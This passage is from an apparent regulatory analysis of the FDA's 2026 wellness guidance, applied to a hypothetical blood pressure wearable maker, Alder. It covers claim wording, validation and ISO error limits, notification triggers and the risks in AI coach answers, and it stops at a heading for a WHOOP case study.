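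The bedtime advice is acceptable because it concerns sleep and recovery. If Alder had written "go to bed earlier to bring your blood pressure down", it would have come closer to treating hypertension by offering a way to lower blood pressure, even though the sentence names no disease.

Alder can keep the plainer version of the sharing button. Deoras said at the town hall that patients may choose to share readings from wellness products with their healthcare provider. The draft button failed because Alder built it for a medication review. A user who exports the same readings and takes them to a cardiologist chooses to do so without Alder's prompting.

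The FDA's list mentions equivalence and substitution but does not explicitly mention the claim to beat the pharmacy's monitor. McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* interprets the guidance as also ruling out comparative or superiority claims against cleared devices. That seems right for claims about accuracy, because a band that measures better than a cleared monitor must be at least equivalent to it. A comparison of battery life or comfort should not raise the same problem, although McGuireWoods' wording would cover it.

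Checking each line separately can miss the overall impression. The National Law Review advises makers to review marketing, in-app text, dashboards, notifications and support content together. Alder's rewritten advertisement could still fail if it ran over footage of a physician reading the app at a patient's bedside, because the setting implies clinical use. A help page that tells customers how to use the readings at a blood pressure checkup would also imply clinical use.

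### When a product may name a disease

The conflict described under A2 affects Alder's sentence about exercise. The FDA accepts some claims that name high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes, but bars disease names in sensor products. The agency gave two different answers at its town hall. Deoras said that products with disease-related claims do not perform non-invasive sensing, and under that answer Alder would have to delete the sentence. But the slide on which Roberts and Deoras listed the disqualifying content makes an exception for products that refer to diseases in a way that fits the second category of wellness claims (A2). Under that exception, Alder could keep the sentence. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because the slide is about sensing products and its exception would be pointless if none of them could make an A2 claim. Deoras left the exception out when presenting the slide,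 and the guidance does not contain it.

The third of the six conditions supports the stricter answer. It excludes sensor products intended to mitigate or prevent disease, and the FDA has held since 2019 that A2 claims relate to those purposes. A band with an A2 claim would therefore fail this condition, however modestly the claim is worded.

The main evidence for the looser answer is Product Z, the activity and sleep tracker that may mention type 2 diabetes. Henry Roberts, a digital health specialist at the agency, repeated that example at the town hall. Later in the presentation, Deoras described the accelerometer that measures sleep in Example 7 as a form of non-invasive sensing. If Product Z also tracks sleep with an accelerometer, it is a sensing product that the FDA allows to mention a disease. The agency doesn't say how Product Z collects its data, so it could instead be a diary that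 users fill in.

Lawyers have mostly applied the bar on disease references without an exception. Loeb & Loeb and King & Spalding both write that a blood pressure wearable can qualify if it makes no reference to a specific disease. Cooley hopes the FDA will use public comments to reconcile the text. Until the agency does so in writing, Alder has little to gain from keeping the sentence. If Alder wants to discuss high blood pressure, it could use a separate meal-planning app that takes no sensor data.

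Loeb & Loeb suggest that disclaimers or contraindications (warnings that certain people should not use a product) might keep a blood pressure sensor from implying a medical use. But a warning such as "not for people with hypertension" names a disease, which could itself imply a medical use. Example 8 suggests that a maker may name a disease to exclude people who have it. The maker in that example warns people with diabetes and prediabetes not to use the product, and the FDA still accepts the claim as a wellness claim, rejecting the product only because it pierces the skin. The general disclaimer in Example 9, against diagnosing "any condition or disorder", is safer because it doesn't name a disease.

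### When a product may monitor

The FDA lists "monitoring" among the medical purposes that disqualify a sensor product, but it also uses the word for products it accepts. Its list of acceptable claims includes monitoring heart rate during recreation. The product in Example 5 monitors pulse rate and oxygen saturation during exercise and hiking, and the athletes' wearable in Example 9 is for "monitoring of several parameters", including lactate.

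This conflict is easier to resolve than the one over disease names, because "of a disease or condition" can apply to every item in the guidance's phrase "screening, diagnosis, monitoring, alerting, or management of a disease or condition". On that reading, a maker may monitor a bodily quantity but not a disease. The examples make sense only on this reading, since a ban on all monitoring would exclude products that the FDA explicitly accepts. McGuireWoods similarly writes that products monitoring pulse rate or oxygen saturation during exercise or hiking can qualify when their makers present them as fitness or recreational support.

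A company could tell hikers to "see how your oxygen level changes as you climb", but not to "catch altitude sickness early", because altitude sickness is a medical condition. A cyclist's wearable could show how hemoglobin changes over a training camp at altitude, but its maker could not sell it for spotting anemia, which doctors diagnose from low hemoglobin. In each example, the sensor and the displayed range could be identical whichever claim the company made.

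The distinction is weaker for blood pressure, because people with hypertension watch the same number that Alder displays. "Keep an eye on your blood pressure" names no disease and might be acceptable on a recovery screen next to sleep and training data. Adding "between checkups" gives the message a medical context, which is enough to disqualify the band under the FDA's warning in Example 7, even though the message still names no disease.

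## Check the evidence behind a clinical-looking number

The line "Last night: 124/79" was acceptable in Alder's app only if the company had validated its estimates. The FDA requires that validation but sets no minimum standard for the evidence. A company that ran a month-long clinical study and one that tested a few employees in an afternoon could both describe their readings as validated.

### What "validated" means

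In the 2026 guidance, the FDA bars clinical-looking values "unless validated (e.g. manufacturer testing, peer-reviewed clinical literature) to reflect those values". "Those values" are the ones used in medicine, so the evidence should compare the band's figure with a clinical measurement of the same quantity. Showing that the band gives repeatable readings would not be enough, because a band can be consistently wrong.

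The words in parentheses allow makers to do the testing themselves, but the FDA doesn't explicitly require published research to cover the maker's own product. A company could cite a paper that tested its own band, a paper on a competitor's band with a similar sensor, or general research linking the shape of the pulse wave to blood pressure. Only the first would show how closely the band's numbers match a cuff's, because the other two don't test the company's own software.

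Asked at the FDA's February town hall what counts as validation, Aneesh Deoras said the policy has "no specific requirements for validation". He encouraged makers to consider relevant FDA guidance, FDA-recognized technical standards, the requirements of professional societies "and other criteria". He also said the FDA may ask for a summary of any results a maker does not publish. A maker should therefore have a written report ready before the feature goes on sale, although customers have no equivalent right to see one.

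The FDA has not said what it would do if it found a summary weak. It would presumably treat the values as unvalidated, which would put the product outside the policy and under the ordinary device rules.

It is also unclear which of a product's readings need evidence. Example 7, the activity and recovery band, requires validated values for blood pressure but doesn't mention validation for pulse rate. When Deoras presented the example, he said the band qualifies if "the physiologic parameters are validated", which would cover both. Validating both is safer, since a pulse rate in beats per minute also looks the same as a clinical reading.

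Evidence that a wearable measures one thing accurately does not validate its other readings. *From Sensors to Systems* (2026), a review of wearable monitoring, warns against assuming that a device validated for heart rate or step count is also valid for outputs such as sleep quality. It also cites an estimate that about 11% of wearables on the market have been validated for at least one bodily measurement. Someone checking a "validated wearable" should therefore ask which of its readings the maker tested.

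### What the FDA recommends for medical versions

Companies that want clearance for a cuffless monitor get much more detailed advice in the FDA's draft guidance of January 23, 2026, which covers the clinical testing that supports a submission. The FDA labels the draft "not for implementation" on its web page, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. The draft status matters less than usual because the FDA says on the same page that the recommendations reflect its current review practices.

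The two documents compare as follows:

| Question | Wellness guidance | Draft for cuffless medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What tests? | Not specified | Static, stability and change tests, where they apply |
| Compared with what? | Not specified beyond reflecting clinical values | A cuff and stethoscope for occasional readings, or a line in the artery for continuous ones |
| How many people? | Not specified | At least 85 aged 21 to 50, and typically 85 more for each special population |
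| Which skin tones? | Not specified | At least 25% of participants in each of three bands |
| How much error? | Not specified | Mean error within 5 mmHg and standard deviation under 8, plus a second limit |
| Who tests? | The maker may | The maker may, and the FDA reviews the results |
| Who sees the results? | Publication encouraged; the FDA may ask for a summary | The FDA, in the submission |

The draft does not require an independent laboratory, so a company taking the medical route can also test its own product, but FDA staff examine the study before the product goes on sale.

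The minimum of 85 participants is for one age group. At least 30% should be women and at least 30% men. If the device is also for people over 50, the FDA recommends 85 more participants from that group, with at least 20% of them in its oldest decade. A monitor for adults of all ages would therefore need at least 170 participants. That total doesn't count participants from other special populations, such as children, pregnant women, people with irregular heart rhythms and people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels.

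The FDA classifies skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). It recommends that at least a quarter of participants fall in each of the ranges 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. For a group of 85, that means at least 22 people in each range. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light optical sensors rely on, so a test on mostly light-skinned volunteers could miss errors that affect people with darker skin.

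The three tests cover different ways in which a cuffless estimate can go wrong:

- The static test checks accuracy soon after setup. It applies to every cuffless device that reports an absolute blood pressure.
- The stability test checks whether the device stays accurate for as long as its label promises. If a maker promises 28 days between cuff readings, the FDA suggests testing on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28, at varying times of day where possible.
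- The change test checks whether the device follows a real rise or fall. The FDA defines a large change as at least 15 mmHg for systolic pressure (the upper number) and 10 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lower one). At least 30% of the measurements should be large increases and at least 30% large decreases.

The stability test applies to products that need initialization (a starting reading from a cuff) or otherwise store information about an earlier state. The change test applies to those products and to any that calibrate their output with personal details such as age or weight. A model can use the fact that a user is 62 and overweight to produce a plausible blood pressure with little sensor data, but that estimate would not change when the user's pressure did.

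All of this assumes a person sitting at rest. Posture matters partly because of gravity. Raising the wrist 10 cm above the heart lowers the pressure in the wrist's arteries by about 8 mmHg, even if nothing else changes. A maker that promises readings during sleep, exercise or walking may need further tests. The FDA recommends that makers ask for its feedback before starting a study of any new cuffless device.

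A company's statement that it followed a recognized standard is also worth checking. The FDA only partly recognizes IEEE 1708, an engineering standard for wearable cuffless devices. It does not accept one of the 2014 edition's measurement methods as valid, and it finds no statistical justification for that edition's pass marks. For both, it refers makers to ISO 81060-2, the international standard for clinical testing of automated blood pressure monitors.

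### What the error limits allow

The draft applies two pass criteria from ISO 81060-2 separately to each test and each intended population. Under the first, the mean error must be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, and the standard deviation of the errors must be below 8 mmHg. The mean error is the average of the device's readings minus the reference readings. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a device that reads 20 mmHg too high for half its users and 20 mmHg too low for the rest has a mean error of zero. Its standard deviation would still be high, because that measures how widely the errors scatter.

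A device can meet these limits and still give individual readings that are off by more than 5 mmHg. If its errors followed a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the maximum allowed, about one reading in five would be off by more than 10 mmHg. With a mean error of 5 mmHg and the same standard deviation, it would be about three in ten.

The second criterion, which applies to each participant's averaged readings, rules out such combinations by lowering the permitted standard deviation as the mean error grows. The limit is just under 7 mmHg for a device with no mean error and just under 5 mmHg for one with a mean error of 5 mmHg. A company that advertises "within 5, plus or minus 8" is citing only the first criterion.

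### A product that repeats its starting reading

ISO 81060-2 was designed around monitors that take a new measurement each time they inflate a cuff. A cuffless product that starts from a cuff reading can also score well just by staying close to that reading. In the extreme case, it could repeat the stored cuff reading every morning without using its sensor.

Suppose that over the following month the users' true systolic pressures vary around their starting values with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, and that rises and falls balance out. The product's errors then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. That meets both ISO criteria. The same product does badly in a change test in which 30% of readings are 15 mmHg above the starting value, 30% are 15 below it and the rest are unchanged:

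| Test | True pressure | Errors of the repeating product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, just after setup | Close to the starting value | Close to 0 | Passes |
| Stability, days 14 and 28 | Varies with a standard deviation of 6 | Mean 0, standard deviation 6 | Passes |
| Change | 30% up by 15, 30% down by 15, 40% unchanged | Mean 0, standard deviation 11.6 | Fails |

The last figure is the square root of the average squared error. Sixty percent of the errors have a square of 225 and the rest are zero, so the average is 135 and its square root is about 11.6. The FDA recommends evaluating the change test only on participants whose blood pressure changes enough. That makes the product look even worse, because excluding the unchanged readings pushes the standard deviation toward 15.

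This example also shows why the FDA recommends against pooling results from the three tests. If the static errors had a standard deviation of 3 and each test supplied a third of the readings, the combined standard deviation would be about 7.7, and the product would pass the first criterion without ever having detected a change in anyone's blood pressure.

No company would deliberately sell such a product, but real software can come close. If developers fit a model to people whose blood pressure rarely changes, predictions near the starting value will score well. A wellness company could run the first two tests on healthy volunteers, report the results honestly and call its values validated. The 2026 guidance does not call for the third test. A repeated number arguably doesn't "reflect" the clinical value at all, and the FDA might agree if it asked for a summary, but a customer could not detect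 the repetition from the two error figures.

### What accuracy studies have found

Published studies of cuffless products vary so much that a citation alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A 2026 scoping review (a survey of existing research on a subject), *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, covered 33 primary studies of cuffless devices, any of which could count as "peer-reviewed clinical literature". Some teams calibrated the device with a cuff, others used age, sex, weight or height, and some did not describe their method. The reference measurements came from devices ranging from a home monitor to a line in the artery, and the teams applied several standards.

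In *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* (2025), researchers compared a cuffless wrist monitor with the cuffs that patients used at home. Thirty-eight patients measured their blood pressure with both devices, and 25 of them had at least one week with enough overlapping readings to compare. Their average age was 59, and 21 of the 25 were white. The researchers compared average daytime pressures over 72 periods:

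| | Home cuff, average | Wrist monitor, average | Mean difference and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic (mmHg) | 127.6 | 132.5 | +4.9 ± 11.3 |
| Diastolic (mmHg) | 82.2 | 78.6 | −4.2 ± 7.2 |

The mean systolic difference is just within the 5 mmHg limit, but the standard deviation is well above the limit of 8. If the differences followed a bell curve, the wrist monitor's systolic average would usually be between 17 mmHg below the cuff's and 27 mmHg above it. The two group averages also fall on opposite sides of 130 mmHg, the systolic threshold for hypertension. The diastolic result would meet the first ISO criterion but probably fail the second, which requires a standard deviation below 6 when the mean error is above 4.

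This was not an ISO test, however, and the patients did not take the two sets of readings at the same moments, so some of the scatter is real variation in their blood pressure rather than error in the monitor. But averaging many readings should have removed much of the random error, and the correlation between the two devices' systolic averages was only 0.57, which means one accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. The study is too small to settle how accurate the monitor is, but it shows that a device can have a low mean error even when its readings for individual patients differ considerably from those of their cuffs.

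Other researchers test whether a device follows the normal fall in blood pressure during sleep. In Japan, Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* to assess software that estimates blood pressure in people with hypertension. The study followed criteria from the European Society of Hypertension, whose main test for automatic wearables compares readings taken awake and asleep. This is a natural version of the FDA's change test, and the repeating product would fail it because its readings would show no fall. Peer-reviewed studies are not always independent, and this research team included people from Arblet, a Tokyo company, as well as the University of Osaka.

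Studies of blood pressure during sleep usually compare the wearable with an ambulatory monitor, a cuff that inflates automatically through the day and night. Hongyo and colleagues note that the cuff can disturb sleep. A 2026 study of a cuffless ring, *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device*, cites evidence that only half of patients show the same night-time pattern when they wear an ambulatory monitor a second time. Disagreement between a wearable and one night of cuff readings is therefore not entirely due to error in the wearable.

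Some cuffless products may work well for particular people under particular conditions. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* (2026), a review of wearables in general, reports that accuracy varies substantially by device type, measurement and population. A careful claim would state which group the maker tested and under what conditions.

### The proposal for minimum standards

Researchers at Duke University argue that the FDA should say what validation requires. Their commentary, "Unaddressed implications of the FDA's 2026 guidance on wellness devices", appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on June 23, 2026 (announced in Moertl, 2026, *New FDA Guidance Comment Published in Nature BME*). One of its writers, Jessilyn Dunn, directs a Duke laboratory that develops health measures from wearable data.

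Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) made an earlier version of this argument in *General Wellness or Medical Device?*, which identifies four gaps in the guidance: its weak validation requirement, its failure to address the harm that misleading information can do, its inconsistent boundary between wellness and medical use, and the risk of a fragmented market. They fear a "two-tier digital health ecosystem" that would confuse consumers and make it harder to bring good wearables into medical care.

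*When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (Martinez, 2026), the university's account of the commentary, reports the researchers' concern that the FDA sets no minimum validation standards for study design, sample size, participant diversity, independent testing or public reporting. The researchers want minimum standards for wellness products that produce clinically relevant measurements, and more openness about how well those products perform. They also suggest that makers disclose when the FDA has not evaluated, cleared or approved a measurement.

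The researchers are right about the text, and Deoras' answer at the town hall confirms it. Dunn slightly overstates the change in telling Martinez that makers of products with clinically relevant outputs previously had to demonstrate validity to the FDA. The agency took that position on blood pressure, but it had already accepted some oxygen products as wellness products. Independent testing would go further than the draft for medical devices, which lets companies run their own studies. There is still a reasonable case for independent testing, because no one has the job of checking the studies behind a wellness band, as FDA reviewers do for a cleared device.

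The usual reply to proposals like this is that people who follow trends for their own interest need less accuracy than a doctor making a diagnosis. Some wearables researchers accept the general principle. *Women's Health Wearables* (2026) argues that evidence should be proportional to the clinical consequences of a product's use. Under that standard, a tool for personal awareness may need only technical validity and a plausible link to the body, while one that supports clinical decisions needs much stronger evidence. *The WEAR-BOT checklist* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in wearable studies, also favors thresholds suited to how people will use a device.

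The reply is correct when the error is a fixed offset. If a band reads 8 mmHg too high every night, its readings would be unsuitable for diagnosis, but its owner can still see that their blood pressure was higher last week than the week before. Some of the scatter in the COOL-BP study could be of this kind, with each patient's monitor wrong by a steady amount, though the overall figures can't show how much.

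Other errors damage trends more than they damage averages. The repeating product has an excellent average error but shows no trend at all. Random error can also hide changes over short periods. If a band's nightly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the error in the difference between two nights has a standard deviation of about 11 mmHg. Comparing two weekly averages reduces that to about 4 mmHg, so a real rise of 10 mmHg would usually show, but a rise of 3 mmHg would be hard to distinguish from random error. Averaging does not help if the estimate slowly drifts away from its last cuff reading.

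The argument about trends therefore supports using a different test, but not an easier one. A maker that promises only trends could reasonably skip strict limits on the mean error, but it would need good results in a change test, which is the hardest part of the FDA's draft to run. The argument is also weaker for a band that displays 124/79 than for one that displays an arrow, because a wearer can compare 124/79 with a pharmacy monitor or a chart of normal values, even if the maker meant it only to show trends.

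### What Alder should have on file

Alder sells Morning Pressure to adults of all ages. Suppose it asks them for a new cuff reading every 28 days. If Alder followed the FDA's draft, it would recruit at least 170 people, half of them over 50. It would test them just after initialization, around day 14, on day 28, and in a separate change test. The band would have to meet the error limits in each age group and each test. Alder would also need overnight data, because its feature works while people sleep and the standard tests use people who are awake and sitting down.

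The wellness policy does not require any of this. A smaller company might not be able to afford it all and would have to choose what to leave out. Using fewer participants would make the results less certain but still test the right thing. Dropping the change test would be worse. Alder tells users that their pressure is "up after three short nights", and without that test it has no good evidence that the band can detect a rise. Dropping the overnight comparison would leave Alder without evidence for the only reading it shows.

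Alder's report should describe the participants, including their ages and skin tones, and state what the reference was and how long after initialization each comparison took place. It should give the mean error and standard deviation for each test separately, along with the number of people or readings the company excluded. It should also name the software version, because an update that changes the estimates could make the old results irrelevant. If Alder changes the model, it should repeat at least the comparisons that the change could affect before describing the new numbers as validated.

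## Check notifications and AI-written advice

Once Alder has evidence for its numbers, it will probably want the app to do more than display them. The app might notify wearers whose readings have risen, or let them ask a chatbot questions. The notifications and the chatbot's answers must meet the same conditions as the rest of the app.

### When a notice may mention a health professional

The FDA bars sensor products from prompting users to take a specific medical step, and a suggestion to see a doctor could easily count as one. The 2026 guidance therefore contains a separate permission. A wellness product may tell a user that evaluation by a healthcare professional "may be helpful" when its outputs "fall outside ranges appropriate for general wellness use". The FDA sets four limits on such a notice:

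- It names no disease or medical condition.
- It does not call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
- It does not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring for managing a disease or condition.

The guidance permits notifications that inform the user, so a band that automatically emailed readings to the wearer's doctor would need some other justification. The FDA accepts a food diary that alerts a healthcare provider or family member to unhealthy eating, but that alert is about a habit. An emailed blood pressure reading would look much more like clinical monitoring.

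### Three sample notices

This notice passes, provided Alder has validated its estimates:

> "Your overnight blood pressure estimates were higher than usual for you this week. Evaluation by a health professional may be helpful."

It compares the wearer only with their own earlier readings, and it leaves the decision about seeing anyone to them.

This one fails:

> "Your blood pressure was above 130/80 again last night. See your doctor this week. We'll alert you every morning until it comes down."

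The notice uses a clinical threshold, 130/80, and tells the user to "see your doctor this week", although it doesn't mention a disease or use the word "abnormal". Repeating the alert daily until the pressure falls is also hard to distinguish from managing high blood pressure.

The third is doubtful:

> "Your blood pressure was high last night. Evaluation by a health professional may be helpful."

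This notice relies on Deoras' town hall remark that a notification may call a reading high. But under the written guidance, a notice may not call a reading abnormal, and many people would take "high" to mean abnormal. "High blood pressure" is also the everyday name of a disease, and the FDA uses it that way in its list of chronic illnesses. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, distinguishes "higher", which describes a change from a person's baseline, from "high blood pressure", which suggests a comparison with diagnostic thresholds. Alder would lose little by writing "higher than usual for you", and the notice would no longer depend on a spoken remark.

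### Choosing a trigger without a clinical threshold

The FDA doesn't say where the wellness range ends, but Alder's software needs a cutoff for sending notices. A systolic pressure of 130 would be a poor choice, even if the notice left the figure out. Omitting it would satisfy the limit on clinical thresholds as written, because that limit concerns what the notice contains. But a product's design also counts as evidence of its intended use, and a band that sends a notice at the level where doctors diagnose hypertension looks like a band for detecting hypertension. Moving the cutoff to 140 or 180 doesn't help much, since US doctors use those values as thresholds too.

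Deoras accepted notices based on values typical for the user, so a trigger based on the wearer's own readings is the safest choice legally. Suppose a wearer's overnight systolic estimates average 119 with a standard deviation of 7, and Alder sends a notice whenever an estimate is more than two standard deviations above the average (above 133). If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of nights will exceed that by chance, so the wearer would get about eight notices a year without any real change in blood pressure. Applying the same rule to weekly averages would reduce that to about one a year.

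A personal trigger works badly for the people who most need a notice. Under the same rule, a wearer whose estimates average 152 would get no notice until an estimate exceeded 166. A baseline that moves with the wearer also hides slow changes. If someone's pressure rises by 1 mmHg a month for two years, a total of 24 mmHg, a 30-day average trails it by only about 0.5 mmHg, so the rise alone never triggers a notice. Alder could catch the slow rise by also comparing each month with the wearer's first month, but it would need an outside standard to catch pressure that was already high on the first day.

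One such standard would be the range among Alder's healthy customers. The FDA's phrase "ranges appropriate for general wellness use" suggests a range shared by many people. But the top of that range could be close to a clinical threshold, and the FDA hasn't said whether it would accept such a range. The wearer at 152 might also exceed the range every night. Nightly notices would start to look like ongoing alerts, so Alder would need to cap how often it sends them.

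If Alder keeps the personal trigger, it should explain what it means when a user gets no notice. It could say, "We compare you only with yourself, so no notice doesn't mean your blood pressure is healthy." This wording doesn't mention a disease or a threshold.

### What an AI coach may answer

The Congressional Research Service noted in February 2026 that the guidance does not specifically address AI, and that developers and consumers can't always tell whether a wearable's AI analysis falls under the wellness policy. But the FDA's conditions cover a product's "claims, functionality, or outputs", and a sentence generated by a language model is an output. The conditions don't distinguish between sentences written by a model and those written by an employee.

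The FDA's guidance lets wellness products show trends and relate readings to sleep or stress, which is a form of interpretation. Software risks falling outside the guidance when it interprets a reading in terms of disease or treatment. Karow sees a stricter line forming between collecting data, which a wellness product may do, and interpreting it.

Suppose Alder adds a chatbot to its app and advertises it as "a smarter way to recover". The chatbot has access to the wearer's estimates, which averaged 134/84 over the past month. The wearer types, "Is my blood pressure too high?" The words "too high" ask for a comparison with some standard, and a model that has learned from medical text can easily supply one. These are some of the sentences it might generate:

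| Generated sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| "Your average this month was 134/84, up from 128/81 last month." | Passes, given validation |
| "Your estimates were higher after nights with less than six hours of sleep." | Passes: relates the readings to sleep |
| "I can't judge whether that is too high. Evaluation by a health professional may be helpful." | Probably passes: close to the permitted notice |
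| "That is above 130/80, so it counts as stage 1 hypertension." | Fails: clinical threshold and disease name |
| "If you take blood pressure tablets, ask about a higher dose." | Fails: treatment guidance |
| "No, that's nothing to worry about." | Probably fails: in effect rules out a disease |

The hypertension sentence answers the question most directly and roughly matches US guidelines for such an average, although a doctor would want proper cuff readings before making a diagnosis. The sentence would still put the product outside the policy as written. Alder's advertising mentions only recovery, but the app's own text counts too.

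The reassuring sentence may do more harm. It contains no disease name or threshold, so a filter for those would miss it. Yet someone whose average is above the diagnostic threshold would read that nothing is wrong. In 2025, the FDA warned WHOOP about the same kind of false reassurance.

Automatically written summaries carry the same risk. A monthly report might begin "Your blood pressure was well controlled," but doctors use "controlled" for patients whose hypertension is responding to treatment. A model could pick up the phrase from medical writing without anyone at Alder choosing it.

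### How much one bad sentence matters

The FDA has not said whether a single AI-generated sentence disqualifies a product. Read literally, the guidance excludes a product if its functionality includes "any of" the listed content. But a rare answer that Alder tried to prevent is weaker evidence of intended use than a line its designers put on every screen. Alder's position would be worse if it found such answers in its logs and didn't change the coach.

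A reviewer can read every sentence of fixed text before launch but can only sample generated text. Suppose 200,000 wearers each ask the coach about their blood pressure once a month, and one answer in 1,000 names a disease or threshold. The coach would produce 200 such answers a month. If Alder's staff read 300 test answers and found no violations, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true violation rate was below about 1%. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers without a violation.

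Limiting what the model writes about may be easier. Alder could detect questions about whether a reading is too high and return a fixed answer that its staff have checked, leaving the model to discuss sleep and training. Withholding the estimates from the coach would be less effective, because a wearer can type them in.

A fixed answer is also best when a wearer mentions chest pain. Telling that person to call emergency services is literally a prompt for specific clinical action, and the guidance has no exception for emergencies. Alder should show the message anyway, because it responds to a symptom the wearer reported and does not depend on the band's estimate, and the FDA is very unlikely to prefer that Alder show nothing.

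### What makers say about coaches now on sale

Google Health Coach runs on Google's Gemini models and is available to subscribers with a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. Users can ask it about their sleep or how their resting heart rate has changed over a year. Google says the coach is not for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing any medical condition and tells people not to use it for a serious disease. It also says the coach can't analyze diagnostic images or assess photos of symptoms. But users can add their medical records to a conversation to "get insights". Records often contain diagnoses and prescriptions, so a question about fitness is more likely to produce an answer about disease when they are included.

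Oura Advisor combines the ring maker's own algorithms with a large language model. Oura says its ring is not a medical device and is not for diagnosing, treating or monitoring illness. It also asks customers not to change their medication, nutrition or workouts without consulting a medical professional. That request is sensible for medication, but for workouts it seems inconsistent with a feature that Oura describes as personalized advice to "optimize activity". Customers could hardly follow that advice without changing what they do, so the FDA would probably give this part of the warning little weight.

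Oura's app offers a separate service for medical questions, provided by a company called Counsel. Counsel's medical AI gives initial answers, and customers can also message its doctors. A wellness coach could refer the question about high blood pressure to a service like this, though that leaves open whether the medical AI is itself a device.

WHOOP says its chat feature, WHOOP Coach, uses biometric data and the user's goals to recommend workouts and provide nutrition coaching. In its App Store description, WHOOP says its products are not medical devices and should not replace professional medical advice.

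In these disclaimers, the companies mostly describe what they intend their products to be used for. Only Google, in its statement about images and photos, says that its software cannot generate a particular kind of answer.

A company may treat AI advice as unregulated even when its sensor is regulated. In 2024, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personalized wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission before launch.

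### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024 and generative AI in mental health devices in November 2025. According to Mondaq, experts called for a clearer framework to separate medical devices from general wellness products. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the 2025 meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The wellness guidance, which the FDA issued two months later, addresses neither point.

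The FDA's fullest statement since then is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. The paper also does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

The FDA's discussion paper centers on a grid for judging risk. One axis is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk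 score is non-directive, while urging someone to seek emergency care directs action. Wrong advice on adjusting insulin could have far more serious consequences than wrong advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy.

A non-directive output can still fall outside the wellness policy. A cardiovascular risk score contains no instructions, but it refers to disease, so a sensor product that displayed one would not qualify. Non-directive outputs can also be risky. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the FDA sees significant risk in measurements that users cannot check for themselves, and Alder's overnight reading of 124/79 is one such measurement.

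The paper is more useful to Alder for its discussion of wording. An output can direct action without words such as "should" or "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). An example would be "Most people with your readings call their doctor within the week". The FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an output less directive. This doesn't conflict with the permission for notices, because a permitted notice suggests an evaluation without giving other advice, whereas a disclaimer follows advice that the user has already read.

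The FDA also asks how to assess conversations that begin with information and move toward instructions. A wearer might ask why last night's estimate rose, then mention that a new pill makes them dizzy, and finally ask whether they can skip tonight's dose. Alder would miss this shift if it tested its coach only on single questions.

The paper leaves most matters open, and the questions about testing and monitoring concern only software that is legally a device:

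| Issue | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Does using AI make a product a device? | Settled: no, the function has to meet the legal definition |
| May a wellness wearable generate text that names a disease? | The written policy bars disease references in sensor products, but the FDA has not applied it to AI by name |
| Which AI functions are devices, and which are wellness? | Not answered, and not the subject of the paper |
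| When does information become directive? | Asked |
| How should a company test open-ended answers? | Asked: the FDA suggests benchmark tests of the finished product, then checks in realistic use |
| Can monitoring after sale make up for uncertainty before it? | Asked |
| What should a company do when a supplier updates the underlying model? | Asked |

Alder should consider supplier updates even if its coach is not a device. If it builds the coach on another company's model, an update to that model could change the coach's answers overnight, and 3,000 clean answers from the old version would be little evidence of how the new one will answer.

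The missing distinction between devices and wellness products matters most to wearables companies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls it a threshold issue for many developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, arguing that companies might otherwise describe similar products differently. The Chamber's members have an interest in lighter regulation, but worked examples would help FDA reviewers as much as companies.

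The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, since key guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the subject.

A company that wants its coach to answer "yes, that is too high" would need to seek clearance, with little precedent to follow. Apple has clearance for a hypertension notification, but that is a much narrower function than open conversation. The spokesperson said in September that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI, but Innolitics says the agency cleared an UpDoc product that includes a language model in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be counting differently, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product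 as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so the model does not make the medical decisions.

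## A worked case: WHOOP's blood pressure feature

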